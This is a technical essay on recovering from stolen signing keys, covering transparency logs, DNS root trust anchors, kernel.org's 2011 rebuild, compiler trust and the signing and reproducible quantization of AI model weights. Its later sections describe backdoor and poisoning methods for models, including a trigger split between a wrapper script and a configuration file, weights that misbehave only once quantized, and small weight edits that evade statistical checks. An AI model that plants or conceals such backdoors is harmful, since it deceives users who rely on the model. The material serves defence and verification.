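Some systems make a thief leave evidence by requiring frequent new keys. *DECIM*, by Yu, Ryan and Cremers, describes one for encrypted messages. Each user certifies short-lived encryption keys with a long-term signing key, and the short-lived keys all go into a public log. Senders use only keys in the log.

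Suppose a thief copies everything on Robert's phone, and Robert then removes the malware. The thief still has Robert's long-term key, but the phone creates a new encryption key about once a day, so the stolen encryption keys soon stop working. To read later messages, the thief has to certify a new encryption key in Robert's name and put it in the log. Robert's phone checks the log, finds a key it did not create, and warns him. He then has to replace his long-term key.

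The guarantee depends on how long an encryption key may last. Each user sets this limit, typically to two or three days. If Robert chooses two days, cleans his phone on 1 June, and a thief compromises it again on 20 June, he can detect anyone who reads a message sent to it between 3 and 18 June. The guarantee doesn't cover earlier messages because the thief may still hold a working encryption key, or later ones because the thief may control the phone before it has checked the log. A second device can help because it lists when each of his devices last renewed its key. If the list shows activity on a phone that he hasn't used that day, somebody else is using it.

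Yu and colleagues proved the main security property with an automated prover. They estimated that with a billion users, three devices each and a century of records, the checks would need only 2.2 kilobytes of extra data. The design assumes that users can occasionally compare roots over a channel that the attacker doesn't completely control. Otherwise, a dishonest log could show Robert and his correspondents different histories.

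*DECIM* also describes an older method, drifting keys, for small devices such as sensors. The device keeps adding random bits to its key. A thief's copy gains different bits, so a receiver that gets both versions can detect that two parties hold the key. The chance that both copies gain the same ten bits is 1 in 1,024.

*Cryptographic Tamper Evidence* (Itkis, 2003) applies a similar idea to signatures. Its procedure compares two signatures and can determine whether a forger made one of them, even if the forger has learned all the signer's secrets, but it may not identify which one is forged. The users who received rival notices naming keys B and C would be in the same position.

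### What monitoring can miss

A monitor can't detect a theft if the thief hasn't used the key. A year without suspicious entries shows only that nobody has used the key in a way the log records, so an owner with other evidence of theft should still replace it. Changing keys daily doesn't solve this problem. In *DECIM*, a thief who copies the current encryption keys can read messages until those keys expire without creating a log entry.

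If users' software accepts unlogged signatures, a thief can also send a malicious file to one victim without anyone else seeing it. If the software requires signatures to be logged, the thief must make a public entry even to attack one victim. The key's owner may then discover the theft within minutes, but the victim remains in danger if the thief controls the network and can block the warning.

Misuse that looks like normal work is harder to detect. A thief who takes over a build process can release the next version at the usual time, and the log entry will name the right repository and workflow. If the same build process writes the owner's release records, those records will match the log. Comparing the two is more useful if a person confirms each release on a separate system. Using the release key rarely also helps. One extra signature is easy to overlook among 40 automated builds a day,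 but not on a key that signs three sets of model weights a year.

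## Establishing the first trusted key

Hold-downs and transparency logs protect people who already have the right public key. A new user has none, and a long-standing user may have only a key whose private half a thief has copied. A signed introduction helps neither, because every chain of signatures must start from a key that the user trusts for some other reason.

The domain name system's standards do not specify how to establish the first trusted key. In RFC 5011, StJohns explicitly excludes a resolver's initial configuration. If a thief has all of a zone's keys, an administrator may have to reconfigure the resolver by hand. In *DNSSEC Trust Anchor Publication for the Root Zone* (RFC 9718), Abley, Schlyter and colleagues (2025) describe trust in an anchor as "assumed and not derived".

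### Six places to start

| How the user gets the key | What an attacker must control | Can the owner repeat it after a compromise? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the first key seen | The server or connection at first contact | Yes, but every user is at risk again |
| Receives it with software | The software maker's build or update system | Yes, if updates don't depend on the suspect key |
| Buys hardware that contains it | The factory or the chip's design | Often only by replacing the device |
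| Meets the owner | The owner's computer, or a convincing false identity | Yes, but slowly |
| Relies on a witnessed ceremony | The equipment, or enough of the participants | Yes, with preparation |
| Compares fingerprints from several channels | Every channel the user checks | Yes, through channels the intruder didn't reach |

The remote-login program OpenSSH normally accepts the first key it receives from a server, if the user agrees. It stores that key and warns the user if a different one appears later. An attacker therefore has to intercept the first connection and every later one, or the server's real key will trigger the warning.

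Trusting the first key a server provides works much less well after a compromise. Suppose 10,000 people fetch a developer's key for the first time, spread evenly over a year. An intruder who controls the server for one day deceives about 27 of them. If the developer then announces a replacement key and half the users fetch it on the first day, an intruder who controls the server that day deceives 5,000.

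Shipping a key with software is convenient because users already depend on the software's maker. It also suits the domain name system, where a resolver usually needs only the root zone's key (Bortzmeyer, 2025, *RFC 9718 : DNSSEC Trust Anchor Publication for the Root Zone*). But devices that get no updates keep the old key. After the root key changed in October 2026, an ASUS router owner reported that the router's firmware contained only the old key, so name lookups failed when DNSSEC checking was on (Domain Brief, *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*).

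A key fixed in hardware is hard for both an intruder and the owner to change. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that the algorithms behind these keys "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime". Remote attestation usually depends on such keys.

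People who meet to exchange keys usually check each other's identity and compare printed key fingerprints. That shows whose key it is, but not whether the owner's laptop was already infected when it generated the key. In a key ceremony, the owner generates the key on dedicated equipment in front of witnesses, who can check the equipment and each step. The witnesses still have to know what to look for, and ceremonies can go wrong, as one did at the certificate authority eMudhra.

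### The domain name system's root key

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, generates the root key in ceremonies that it films and streams. Its staff follow a published script, and at least three of seven volunteers from outside ICANN must help unlock the hardware that holds the key.

IANA, which publishes the DNS root's trust anchors as part of ICANN, links each key to a ceremony and a signed attestation. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* lists keys from 2010, 2016, 2023 and 2024. IANA abandoned the 2023 key before using it and generated another a year later, so it can evidently repeat the process.

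A ceremony gives evidence to the people who watch it, but everyone else needs a reliable way to get the resulting key into a resolver. IANA publishes an anchor file that lists each root key's hash and validity dates. A second file contains a signature on the anchor file, and a third contains the certificates needed to check that signature. These certificates lead to a certificate authority that ICANN runs itself.

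Abley and colleagues describe two ways to check the anchor file. A user can rely on the website's encrypted connection, which means trusting a commercial certificate authority, or check the file's separate signature. They recommend the signature check for operators who already have the ICANN authority's public key from a trusted independent source.

That condition is easy to overlook because IANA offers all three files on one site. An intruder who controls the site can create a false certificate authority, use it to sign a false anchor file, and post a matching set. A user who downloads all three files will find that they match, so the check won't reveal the intrusion. An operator who saved the certificates earlier would notice the change, though a legitimate update would look much the same at first. IANA last updated the certificates in May 2026.

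IANA used to offer a PGP signature as well. Abley and colleagues dropped it because users first needed a trustworthy way to get the PGP key, which was the same problem they already had with the root key. The objection also applies to ICANN's own certificate authority for anyone who doesn't already have its key.

Most people never see these files, because software vendors distribute the anchors in updates. Abley and colleagues mention that vendors also compare their copies informally. This would expose a false file sent to one vendor, but it might miss one that the site gave to everybody, unless somebody compared it with an older copy.

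Two programs can load different trust anchors from the same genuine file. In RFC 9718's sample file, the anchors that IANA calls KSK-2017 and KSK-2024 both have hashes, but only KSK-2017 has its full public key. Software that accepts hashes loads both anchors, while software that needs full keys loads only KSK-2017. Software that loaded only KSK-2017 would have stopped validating soon after the root switched to KSK-2024 on 11 October 2026, unless it got the new key another way.

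IANA plans to publish each new DNS root key about two years before it is needed, so resolvers should already trust it if the current key is stolen. If a thief had both keys, ICANN could hold another ceremony, publish a new anchor file and ask vendors to distribute it. The stolen root keys would not let the thief sign that file or the vendors' updates.

### Several channels with one weak point

A developer without ICANN's resources can publish a key's fingerprint on its website, its code-hosting page and a social media account. A user who accepts the key only if all three fingerprints match is safe unless an intruder controls all three channels.

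If each account has a 5% chance of being taken over and the accounts have nothing in common, the chance of losing all three is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But the developer may use one internet domain for the website and for the email address that resets the other two passwords. Someone who takes over the domain can then take over all three accounts. The table adds a 1% chance of a domain takeover.

| Arrangement | Chance that an intruder controls every channel |
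|---|---|
| Three unconnected channels | 0.0125% |
| Three channels, all dependent on one domain | 1.01% |
| Four channels, all dependent on one domain | 1.00% |
| Three channels, one of them independent of the domain | 0.06% |
| Three channels whose passwords one administrator keeps in one place, with a 5% chance of theft | At least 5% |

The shared domain makes the arrangement about 80 times weaker, and adding a fourth channel that depends on the same domain hardly helps. Moving one of the original three channels to a separate email address and administrator cuts the risk by a factor of about 16. A shared supplier, such as one company that hosts both the website and the email, has the same effect as a shared domain.

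The probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that users check every channel. A user who checks only the website faces at least a 5% risk. With three unconnected channels, there is also a 14% chance that an intruder controls at least one and can make the fingerprints disagree. The developer should therefore decide beforehand how to settle a disagreement, perhaps by telephone with customers who already know its staff.

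### Rebuilding kernel.org's network of keys

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had to establish trusted keys again after an intrusion at kernel.org, the site that distributes the kernel. On 28 August 2011, the site's administrators discovered that an intruder had gained full control of a server and altered its remote-login software. They asked all 448 account holders to replace their passwords and login keys.

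The code was the easier part to check because the developers use Git, which identifies each version by a hash of its contents and history, and thousands of people had complete copies elsewhere. But the developers couldn't use those copies to determine who should be allowed to upload the next version. An email from a familiar address with a new key attached was weak evidence of who had sent it, since the intruder might have been able to send one too.

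The administrators reopened accounts for developers whose PGP keys other developers had signed. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, generated a new key on 20 September. Developers compared fingerprints and signed each other's keys in person, including at a meeting in Prague that October. Many had worked together for years, so they could recognise one another without relying on any surviving key.

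With 448 people there are 100,128 possible pairs, too many to arrange meetings for. Exchanges between 447 pairs could connect everyone, because a developer can trust a stranger's key through people they both know. But in a network that sparse, one careless signer could admit an impostor and everyone the impostor vouched for, so it is safer for each developer to have signatures from several people who checked separately.

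Kernel.org also stopped relying on a key that its server used to sign releases automatically. Developers now sign releases on their own computers before uploading them, so an intruder on the server can't obtain a valid signature.

A company that no longer trusts any of its signing keys could rebuild the same way, starting from staff who know each other. Its customers would still need to learn the new key, and most of them have never met anyone who works there.

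### When the signature algorithm fails

All these methods assume that only the owner or a thief can have the private half of a key. That stops being true if someone finds a practical way to calculate it from the public half. Keeping the key in a safe or secure hardware then doesn't help, because the attacker doesn't need to break in. Requiring signatures from several keys doesn't help either, because the attacker can repeat the calculation for as many keys as the threshold requires.

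In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview recovered working signing keys from two public keys for HAWK-256, a test version of a proposed US signature standard. The attack took a few hours on one server, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). No deployed system used HAWK. If one had used keys this weak and required signatures from three of five keys, that requirement would probably have delayed the attacker by only a few more hours.

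The domain name system's root is vulnerable to this kind of failure because all three keys in the sample anchor file use the RSA signature method. The standby key protected resolvers against the theft of KSK-2017, but not against a general attack on RSA.

On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive US government networks to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some widely used to sign software, though its guidance did not describe them as broken.

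The next day, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, and distinguished it from Anthropic's theoretical attack on newer, lattice-based methods (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not name the affected algorithms or say whether the attack requires a quantum computer. He expected the attack to stay out of criminals' reach.

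These statements are good evidence that something is wrong with a method in use, but a developer can't tell from them whether its own keys are affected. The Block quotes an investor, Nic Carter, who speculated that the cause may be a faster way to factor large numbers or to solve the discrete logarithm problem. No agency has confirmed this. A fast enough method for factoring would break RSA, and one for discrete logarithms could break elliptic-curve signatures such as ECDSA.

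It would be sensible to add an anchor that uses a different algorithm now, while signatures made with the old one can still authenticate it. Once anyone can forge the old signatures, a notice naming the new key can't be trusted, and the owner has to rely on ceremonies and meetings again. Timestamps, certificates and log signatures that use the broken algorithm also become unreliable. Hashes recorded independently before forgery became possible remain useful, because breaking a signature algorithm doesn't usually break the hash function.

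The replacement should rest on different mathematics. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that, in response to Anthropic's lattice results, a group of cryptographers recommended combining methods with different foundations and making each easy to replace. An attacker has to break both algorithms only if the verifier requires both signatures, since a verifier that accepts either can be defeated by breaking the weaker one.

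Under RFC 5011, a resolver accepts data that leads back to any one of its trust anchors, so adding a second algorithm to the root doesn't protect resolvers from an attack on RSA until they stop trusting the RSA key. Domain Brief reports that ICANN plans to generate an ECDSA key in 2027 and retire the RSA key in 2029. The change won't protect against quantum computers, because a sufficiently powerful one would undermine both RSA and elliptic-curve methods, as Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* explains.

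Official timetables for adopting quantum-resistant signatures are also under review. US agencies have until the end of 2031 to adopt them on their most important systems, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. On 3 December 2026, NIST promised to retire quantum-vulnerable methods sooner but gave no new dates. A company buying hardware with a built-in trust anchor shouldn't wait for those dates. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the NSA's warning that such an anchor may be impossible to replace later.

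### Account names on model hubs

Most people who download model weights don't compare key fingerprints. They enter the name of an account and a model, and the hub sends whatever files the account holder has posted. In practice, the account name is their trust anchor, and the hub's login system and staff determine who controls it.

This helps a developer that has lost all its keys, because the hub can lock the account, remove the intruder and return the account to the developer under the name users already know. But the hub's staff have to recognise the real owner, and an attacker who can deceive them can use the same procedure to take the account.

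An attacker who uses a lookalike account doesn't need to break into anything. Suppose a developer publishes as "examplelab" and an attacker registers "example-lab", uploads altered weights, and signs them with a certificate that correctly names the attacker's account. If the user copied the wrong name from a search result or a forum post, every check passes, because the software cannot detect that the user meant a different developer.

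The developer can't register every similar name. If a hub allows 37 different characters, a ten-character name has 360 variants that differ in just one of them, not counting names with added hyphens or words such as "official". Also, if a developer deletes its account and the hub lets somebody else register the name, any program that still requests the old model may receive the new owner's files.

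Users can reduce the risk by getting the exact account name from the developer's own website and saving it, along with the key's fingerprint or the hash of the version they want. They only have to be careful once, because the software can compare later downloads with the saved record. A company can do this for all its staff by keeping a list of approved accounts. Hubs can help by permanently retiring the names of deleted accounts.

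### Trusting the program that does the checking

A user who has the right key still relies on a program to check the signature. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* described how such a program could mislead its users. It used the example of a compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run.

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
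2. The attacker makes a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it adds both changes.
3. The attacker compiles this source code, installs the resulting compiler and restores the original source.

"Reflections on Trusting Trust" describes a compiler altered in two ways: it adds a backdoor when it compiles the login program, and it adds both alterations when it compiles a new copy of itself. Neither program's source code shows the changes. Rebuilding the compiler from clean source doesn't remove them, because the altered compiler does the rebuilding. Similarly, an attacker with a stolen signing key can sign a false replacement key, then use that key to sign the next one.

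David A. Wheeler proposed a test for suspect compilers in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from a different origin, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the source is the true one and compilation is deterministic, the final program should be bit-for-bit identical to the one the suspect compiler produces from that source.

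A mismatch can have innocent causes, such as a date stored in the program, so the tester has to investigate it. A match means the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, unless the second compiler contains the same trap. The second compiler may have other faults, as long as they don't affect this test. The tester still has to read the source, because the comparison can't detect a backdoor written there.

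Wheeler's test forces an attacker to corrupt two compilers instead of one, though it still requires trusting something. Corrupting both is much harder only if they are independent, as with fingerprints from several channels. If someone built both with the same older compiler, or runs the test on one infected computer, a single attacker may be able to corrupt both.

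## Checking weight files against signatures and sources

A user with the right public key and a sound checking program can test a weight file in two ways. One is to compare its hash with a list that the developer signed. The other, much like Wheeler's test for compilers, is to repeat the step that produced the file and check whether the result is identical. Repeating the step requires no trust in the publisher, but it only works if the user can find out exactly how the publisher made the file.

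### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

CoSAI recommends OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) for the signed list, a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 and published the format that June. Before then, model hubs gave no indication that an uploaded model matched the one its developer had trained, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025).

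Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the guide to the software, describes an OMS signature as a single file with three layers.

- The manifest lists the path and hash of each file in the model's folder.
- An envelope holds the manifest and the signature on it.
- A bundle holds the envelope and whatever the user needs to check the signature, such as a certificate.

The signature is in its own file, so a developer who has replaced a key can sign the same weights again without changing them. Users can therefore still check the weights against hashes they recorded earlier.

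The checking program has no default signer, so the user has to state which key, certificate or identity to accept. Otherwise, an attacker's own valid signature would pass. The check fails if any file is changed, missing or extra. Extra files matter because the software that loads the model may read them.

Users can switch off part of this protection with an option, listed in Sigstore's *Releases*, to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. If a user ignores every unsigned file, an intruder can add a script or a template to the folder and the check will still succeed. The instructions for Granite models in IBM's *Signature verification* skip only two named items, which belong to the version-control program Git.

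### Keys, certificates and short-lived identities

Developers can make an OMS signature in three ways, and each fails differently.

With a bare key, the user gets the developer's public key directly and gives it to the checking program. No authority vouches for the key, so nobody can revoke it centrally. If a thief copies the private key, every user has to learn about the theft and remove the public key by hand.

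With a certificate, an authority can revoke the stolen key, but this helps only those users whose software checks for revocations.

If a developer signs with a short-lived Sigstore identity, an intruder has to take over the developer's account or automated workflow instead of stealing a key. A GitHub workflow's identity is the address of a file in the developer's repository, so someone who can change that file may be able to sign without stealing a password.

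| Method | What an intruder needs | How the developer recovers | What remains a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The secret key | Each user installs a new key | No independent list or dates of bad signatures |
| Certificate | The secret key, or a deceived authority | The authority revokes the certificate and issues another | Some software doesn't check for revocations |
| Short-lived Sigstore identity | The account or workflow | The developer regains control of it | The intruder's signatures still pass |

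Suppose users accept models signed by release@example.com, and an intruder controls that account for two days before the developer regains it and continues under the same name. The intruder's certificates have already expired, so there is nothing left to revoke, but the signatures made with them still carry the accepted name. The developer can use the transparency log to identify which signatures to disown. Users then have to reject those signatures themselves, because the basic check matches only the name and login provider.

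Sigstore is still the easiest of the three to recover from, since the log supplies a dated list of signatures.

### Why a suspect signature needs an earlier hash

After a key theft, a valid OMS signature can't show whether the developer or the thief signed the manifest, but a hash recorded before the theft can still identify the genuine file. A signature file saved before the theft can serve as that record, since it contains the hash of every file in the folder. It is tiny compared with the weights, so users have little reason not to keep a copy. A Sigstore log entry from before the theft serves much the same purpose, because it commits to the contents of the signed manifest.

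CoSAI mentions that a signing program can also combine all the hashes into one, so that other documents can refer to the whole model by a single value. That value depends on which files the program included and whether it hashed large files in portions, so a record that somebody may need years later should contain an ordinary SHA-256 hash for each file.

### How common signatures are

NVIDIA's signing of its own catalogue is the largest known use of OMS. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company signs each model just before publication and marks it with a "Signed" badge. The signature therefore doesn't cover anything that happened between training and publication. One of the examples is Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published these files, but a user who wants to know whether they are Meta's has to rely on NVIDIA or compare them with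 Meta's own release.

NVIDIA also instructs users to download the model, the signature and the certificate from its own service. An intruder who controlled that service could supply a matching set of all three. IANA's trust anchor files have the same weakness.

Very few repositories on Hugging Face used signatures when researchers first measured this. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) examined copies of 63,182 model repositories from August 2022 and found signed commits (records of changes) in 132 of them, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) counted individual commits in a filtered set of repositories. Developers signed about 1,240 of the 2.02 million commits made in 2023, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. The researchers could not find out why the others failed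 because Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' keys.

Both counts predate OMS, so they don't show how many developers use it now. They also measure a weaker safeguard, because a signed commit covers only one change, and an unsigned commit just before or after it can introduce different weights. For comparison, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits in a collection of general software.

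Schorlemmer and colleagues also found that each site's rules had a large effect on whether developers signed their files, but they found no effect from well-known attacks or new security standards. Maven Central, a library of Java packages, requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files had one in 2023. Only 72.9% of those signatures were valid, so about 71% of all files had a valid signature. Most of the invalid signatures were due to expired, missing or faulty keys. A hub that wants signed models would probably have to require signatures and make signing easy.

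OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Google's model hub, Kaggle, automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. This removes nearly all the work of signing for developers, but the hub issues the identities, so an intruder with enough control of it could sign under any user's name. The signature would still expose a change made after signing by someone who controlled only the stored files.

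### Signed weights, unsigned templates

A model's answers also depend on the files used with the weights. A template arranges the user's words before they reach the model, a configuration file supplies settings, and a small wrapper program may edit the answer afterwards. A signature that covers only the weights won't reveal changes to any of these files.

In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested an attack that splits a trigger between a wrapper and a configuration file. The wrapper contains a hidden marker and the configuration file contains two hashes, but neither file looks suspicious on its own. When the program runs, the wrapper checks the marker and its own text against the hashes. If both match, it changes the model's answer, for example by adding a banner.

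In Arif and colleagues' main test of five models, the change appeared in 91–100% of outputs with no defence. When signatures covered the weights but not the wrapper or configuration, it still appeared in 75–82%. The drop is puzzling, since a signature on unchanged weights should not affect a wrapper. Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100% to differences in how the software displays, reads and filters the answers. Scores on six of seven benchmarks moved by less than two percentage points, so a user watching only the model's performance would probably not have noticed the change.

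The result isn't surprising, since a program that handles every answer can also change it, but it shows why a successful check on the weights can give false confidence. Signing the entire folder blocks the attack if the user accepts only the original developer's signature.

### Why the original's signature doesn't cover a quantized copy

Many people download a quantized copy of a model, often made by a stranger, because it needs less memory than the files the developer signed. Quantization changes nearly every byte, so the copy has a different hash and the developer's signature doesn't apply to it.

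The person who made a quantized copy could sign it. The signature would show who released the file, but not whether it was made from the developer's weights, since someone who had added a backdoor could sign just as easily. To check the copy's origin, a user has to quantize the original weights again and compare the result with the copy.

Software developers already do this with programs through reproducible builds, in which independent people compile the same source code and check that they get the same file, bit for bit. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, October 2026) reports that over 96% of the packages in one version of the Linux distribution Debian pass such a test, and examines how many popular quantized models could pass one.

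They examined GGUF, a file format for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. A 4-bit GGUF file stores each weight as a code from 0 to 15, in small blocks of weights that share a scale. Roughly speaking, llama.cpp multiplies the code by the scale to recover the weight. With a scale of 0.02, for example, the code 7 stands for 0.14. The quantizing program tries different scales and keeps the one that loses the least accuracy. It may also use a calibration file, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text.

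The quantized weights can depend on the original weights, the precision chosen for each part of the model, the calibration file and how the quantizing program was compiled. The GGUF file also contains a tokenizer and often a chat template.

### None of 198 popular files passed

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two had no weight file. For the other 198, from 61 publishers, they read the opening part of one file and the model card, which is the repository's written description. A file passed only if the publisher had made the original weights and any calibration file available, and had recorded the version of the quantizing program and the conditions in which it was built.

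| Information available | Repositories, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Original weights and any calibration file | 148 |
| The llama.cpp release, stated on the model card | 19 |
| Compiler, processor type or rounding setting | 0 |
| Everything the test required | 0 |

The figure of 148 is an upper limit because, for a model adapted from another, it may include the parent's weights instead of the adapted ones.

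GGUF has no place to record the compiler or its settings, so a score close to zero was almost inevitable. The zero doesn't mean that anyone tampered with these files or that nobody can reproduce them. A user can guess the missing settings, try them and look for a match. Liu and Tsai matched three files from the sample this way, so at least three of the 198 are reproducible. They did not try to reproduce most of the rest, so the true number could be much higher.

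### Seven of eight files reproduced

The more useful part of the study is a trial on four repositories from one publisher, who discloses more than most. Each contained a 4-bit and an 8-bit copy of a Qwen model, eight target files in all. Liu and Tsai reproduced one file by following the model cards alone. After supplying two settings that the cards left out, they reproduced seven on a computer with an x86 processor, the type in most PCs.

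The first missing setting was the recipe, which gives the precision of each tensor (one of the large tables of numbers that make up a model). The label "Q4_K_M" suggests a standard recipe, but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision. A user can read the actual choices from the finished file. For the smallest of the four models, Liu and Tsai reproduced none of the publisher's 23 versions using the labels and all 23 using the recipes. For an IBM Granite model from the same publisher, 263 of 363 tensors matched before they supplied the recipe, and all 363 matched afterwards.

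The second setting controls whether the processor calculates a × b + c in two steps, rounding after each, or in one step, rounding only once. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. In two steps, it rounds 1.0201 to 1.02 and gets 0, but in one step it gets 0.0001. When two scales are almost equally good, such a difference can change which one the program chooses, and therefore the codes in that block.

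Compilers call the one-step method contraction. For the newer llama.cpp releases, it was off by default on the x86 machine and on by default on a Mac with an Arm processor. Turning contraction off made the 4-bit files from the two machines identical. On Arm, Liu and Tsai reproduced only five of the eight targets, because two of the 8-bit files each had a tensor in which the processors wrote different codes for blocks of zeros. The codes stand for the same values but produce different hashes.

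The file that failed on both machines came from an older release, which adapts the quantizing code to the processor of the computer that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six builds, the best of which matched 170 of 339 tensors. They never found the publisher's settings.

In another test, a calibration file recreated from the same text and program version matched the original in none of its 186 entries. The typical difference was only about 0.006%, but using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore need to supply the calibration file itself, not just instructions for making it.

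The trial did not get from a developer's release to a matching 4-bit file for any model. A publisher usually converts the developer's weights into a 16-bit GGUF file, then quantizes that file. Liu and Tsai reproduced the first step exactly for one model but could not reproduce its 4-bit copy. For the quantized files that matched, they started from the publisher's own 16-bit version and did not test whether it came from the developer's weights.

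### One compiler setting

Liu and Tsai then tested how far changing only the rounding setting could make the outputs agree. Using a newer llama.cpp release, they quantized one 1.5-billion-weight model into four formats on both machines. With the default settings, three of the four formats gave different files on the two machines. With contraction turned off (`-ffp-contract=off`), all four matched. Another developer had already proposed this option for llama.cpp.

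Turning contraction off barely affected quality. On a standard text, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, was 10.750 with contraction off and 10.744 with it on, a difference small enough to be chance. But the quality test covered only one model and one format, and the agreement covers only two combinations of processor and compiler.

By September 2026, llama.cpp had not adopted the proposal. Making it the default would be worthwhile because every new file would be easier to check, but publishers would still have to record the program version, recipe and calibration file.

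### When the files nearly match

A user who can't recreate the publisher's settings may get a file that differs slightly from the published one. Liu and Tsai tested whether the size of the differences can distinguish rounding from tampering.

They measured each change against σ, the standard deviation of the weights in its tensor. In a 4-bit copy, legitimate rounding differences changed 0.22% of the weights, by a median of 0.014σ. Moving a weight's 4-bit code up or down by one typically changed the weight by about 0.27σ, roughly 20 times as much. They therefore counted the weights that changed by more than 0.1σ and treated an unusually high count as a sign of tampering.

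The detection floor is the smallest amount of tampering that this test reliably catches. It was 0.02% of the weights in a tensor in the best case, where the user knew which two environments had produced the files. A user who doesn't know the publisher's environment has to tolerate more legitimate variation. The floor for the whole model rose to about 0.2% across the five pairs of environments used to set the threshold. The model had 1.1 billion weights in the 4-bit format, so an attacker could change around two million of them and stay below the floor.

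Those figures assume that the attacker spreads the changes at random. A few large changes would stay below the count, so Liu and Tsai added a second test for the largest single change, which caught them. An attacker who chose the weights carefully could avoid both tests.

A small measured difference doesn't make a weight file safe. In one demonstration, researchers changed one row of the table that links words to numbers. In this model, the same row also affects how likely the model is to output a particular word next. Every change was 0.1σ or less, and none of the researchers' statistics detected the edit, but the altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method worked on only two of three prompts.

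Exact matching is stronger because the user doesn't have to predict what tampering looks like. Any altered weight changes the hash, however small or well chosen the change is. But a mismatch proves tampering only if every honest attempt would have produced the same file. If the user doesn't know which compiler was used, a mismatch may only mean that they guessed the wrong one.

Checking a random sample of blocks is a poor substitute. If a file has N blocks, an attacker has altered m of them, and the user recomputes k, the chance of finding at least one altered block is

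1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≈ 1 − e^(−km/N),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. The approximation holds when the sample is a small part of the file. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If an attacker has altered 100 of them, the user must check roughly 810,000, or 3% of the file, for a 95% chance of finding one. If the attacker altered a single block, the user must check 95% of the file and might as well check all of it.

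Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest that identifies the original weights, recipe, calibration file and build settings, among other things. Independent people could then repeat the conversion and publish their results in a transparency log, so most users would only have to read the results. The scheme needs at least one honest person to repeat the conversion for each model, which seems plausible for popular models but less so for the thousands that few people download.

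### Malicious originals

If an independent user repeats the conversion and gets exactly the same bytes, the match shows only that the quantized copy came from the original weights. If someone put a backdoor into the original, the copy may contain it too, and the bytes will still match.

Some attacks even depend on an honest conversion. Liu and Tsai cite *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 paper on preparing full-precision weights that behave normally until someone quantizes them. They did not produce a working attack in a small trial of its code, but they accept that their method could not detect such an attack. Behavioural tests of the original weights may also miss it, so the quantized copy needs separate tests.

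The publisher also chooses the recipe and usually the calibration file. A match confirms which ones the publisher used, but does not show that they were harmless.

### A readmission check for an original and its copy

Suppose a company uses a developer's original model and a stranger's 4-bit GGUF copy of it. The developer announces that a thief may have had its signing key since 10 October. On 20 November, the company must decide whether to keep using either model. The company recorded the hashes of the original's 12 files on 5 September and stored them on a separate system. It downloaded the 4-bit copy on 1 November and has no earlier record of it.

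1. The company checks the developer's signature on the original, and it passes. This rules out damage and any intruder who lacked the key, but not the thief.
2. It compares all 12 hashes with the September record. Eleven match, including those of every weight file, but the chat template has changed. The company restores the September template from a backup, confirms its hash and readmits the original.
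3. It converts the original into a 16-bit GGUF file, using the program version that the copy's publisher names. The tensors match those in the publisher's own 16-bit file.
4. It obtains the publisher's calibration file, reads the recipe from the 4-bit copy and quantizes the 16-bit file with contraction off. It then compares the hash of each tensor with the same tensor in the copy. All 300 match.
5. It compares the rest of the copy, including the tokenizer and chat template. The copy contains the altered template from step 2, so the company rejects the downloaded file. It uses its own 4-bit version with the September template instead.

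If the company had stopped at step 4, it would have kept the altered template, because tensor hashes cover only the weights. A hash of the whole file would have exposed the difference, but whole-file hashes can also differ for harmless reasons. For example, llama.cpp writes the calibration file's path on the publisher's computer into the finished file.

Other results would lead to different decisions about the weights.

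| Original matches the earlier record? | Copy matches the new conversion? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Readmit the weights in both |
| Yes | No | Keep the original and replace the copy with the company's own conversion |
| No | Yes | Reject both |
| No record exists | Yes | Hold both until the developer confirms the original's hashes from a safe copy |

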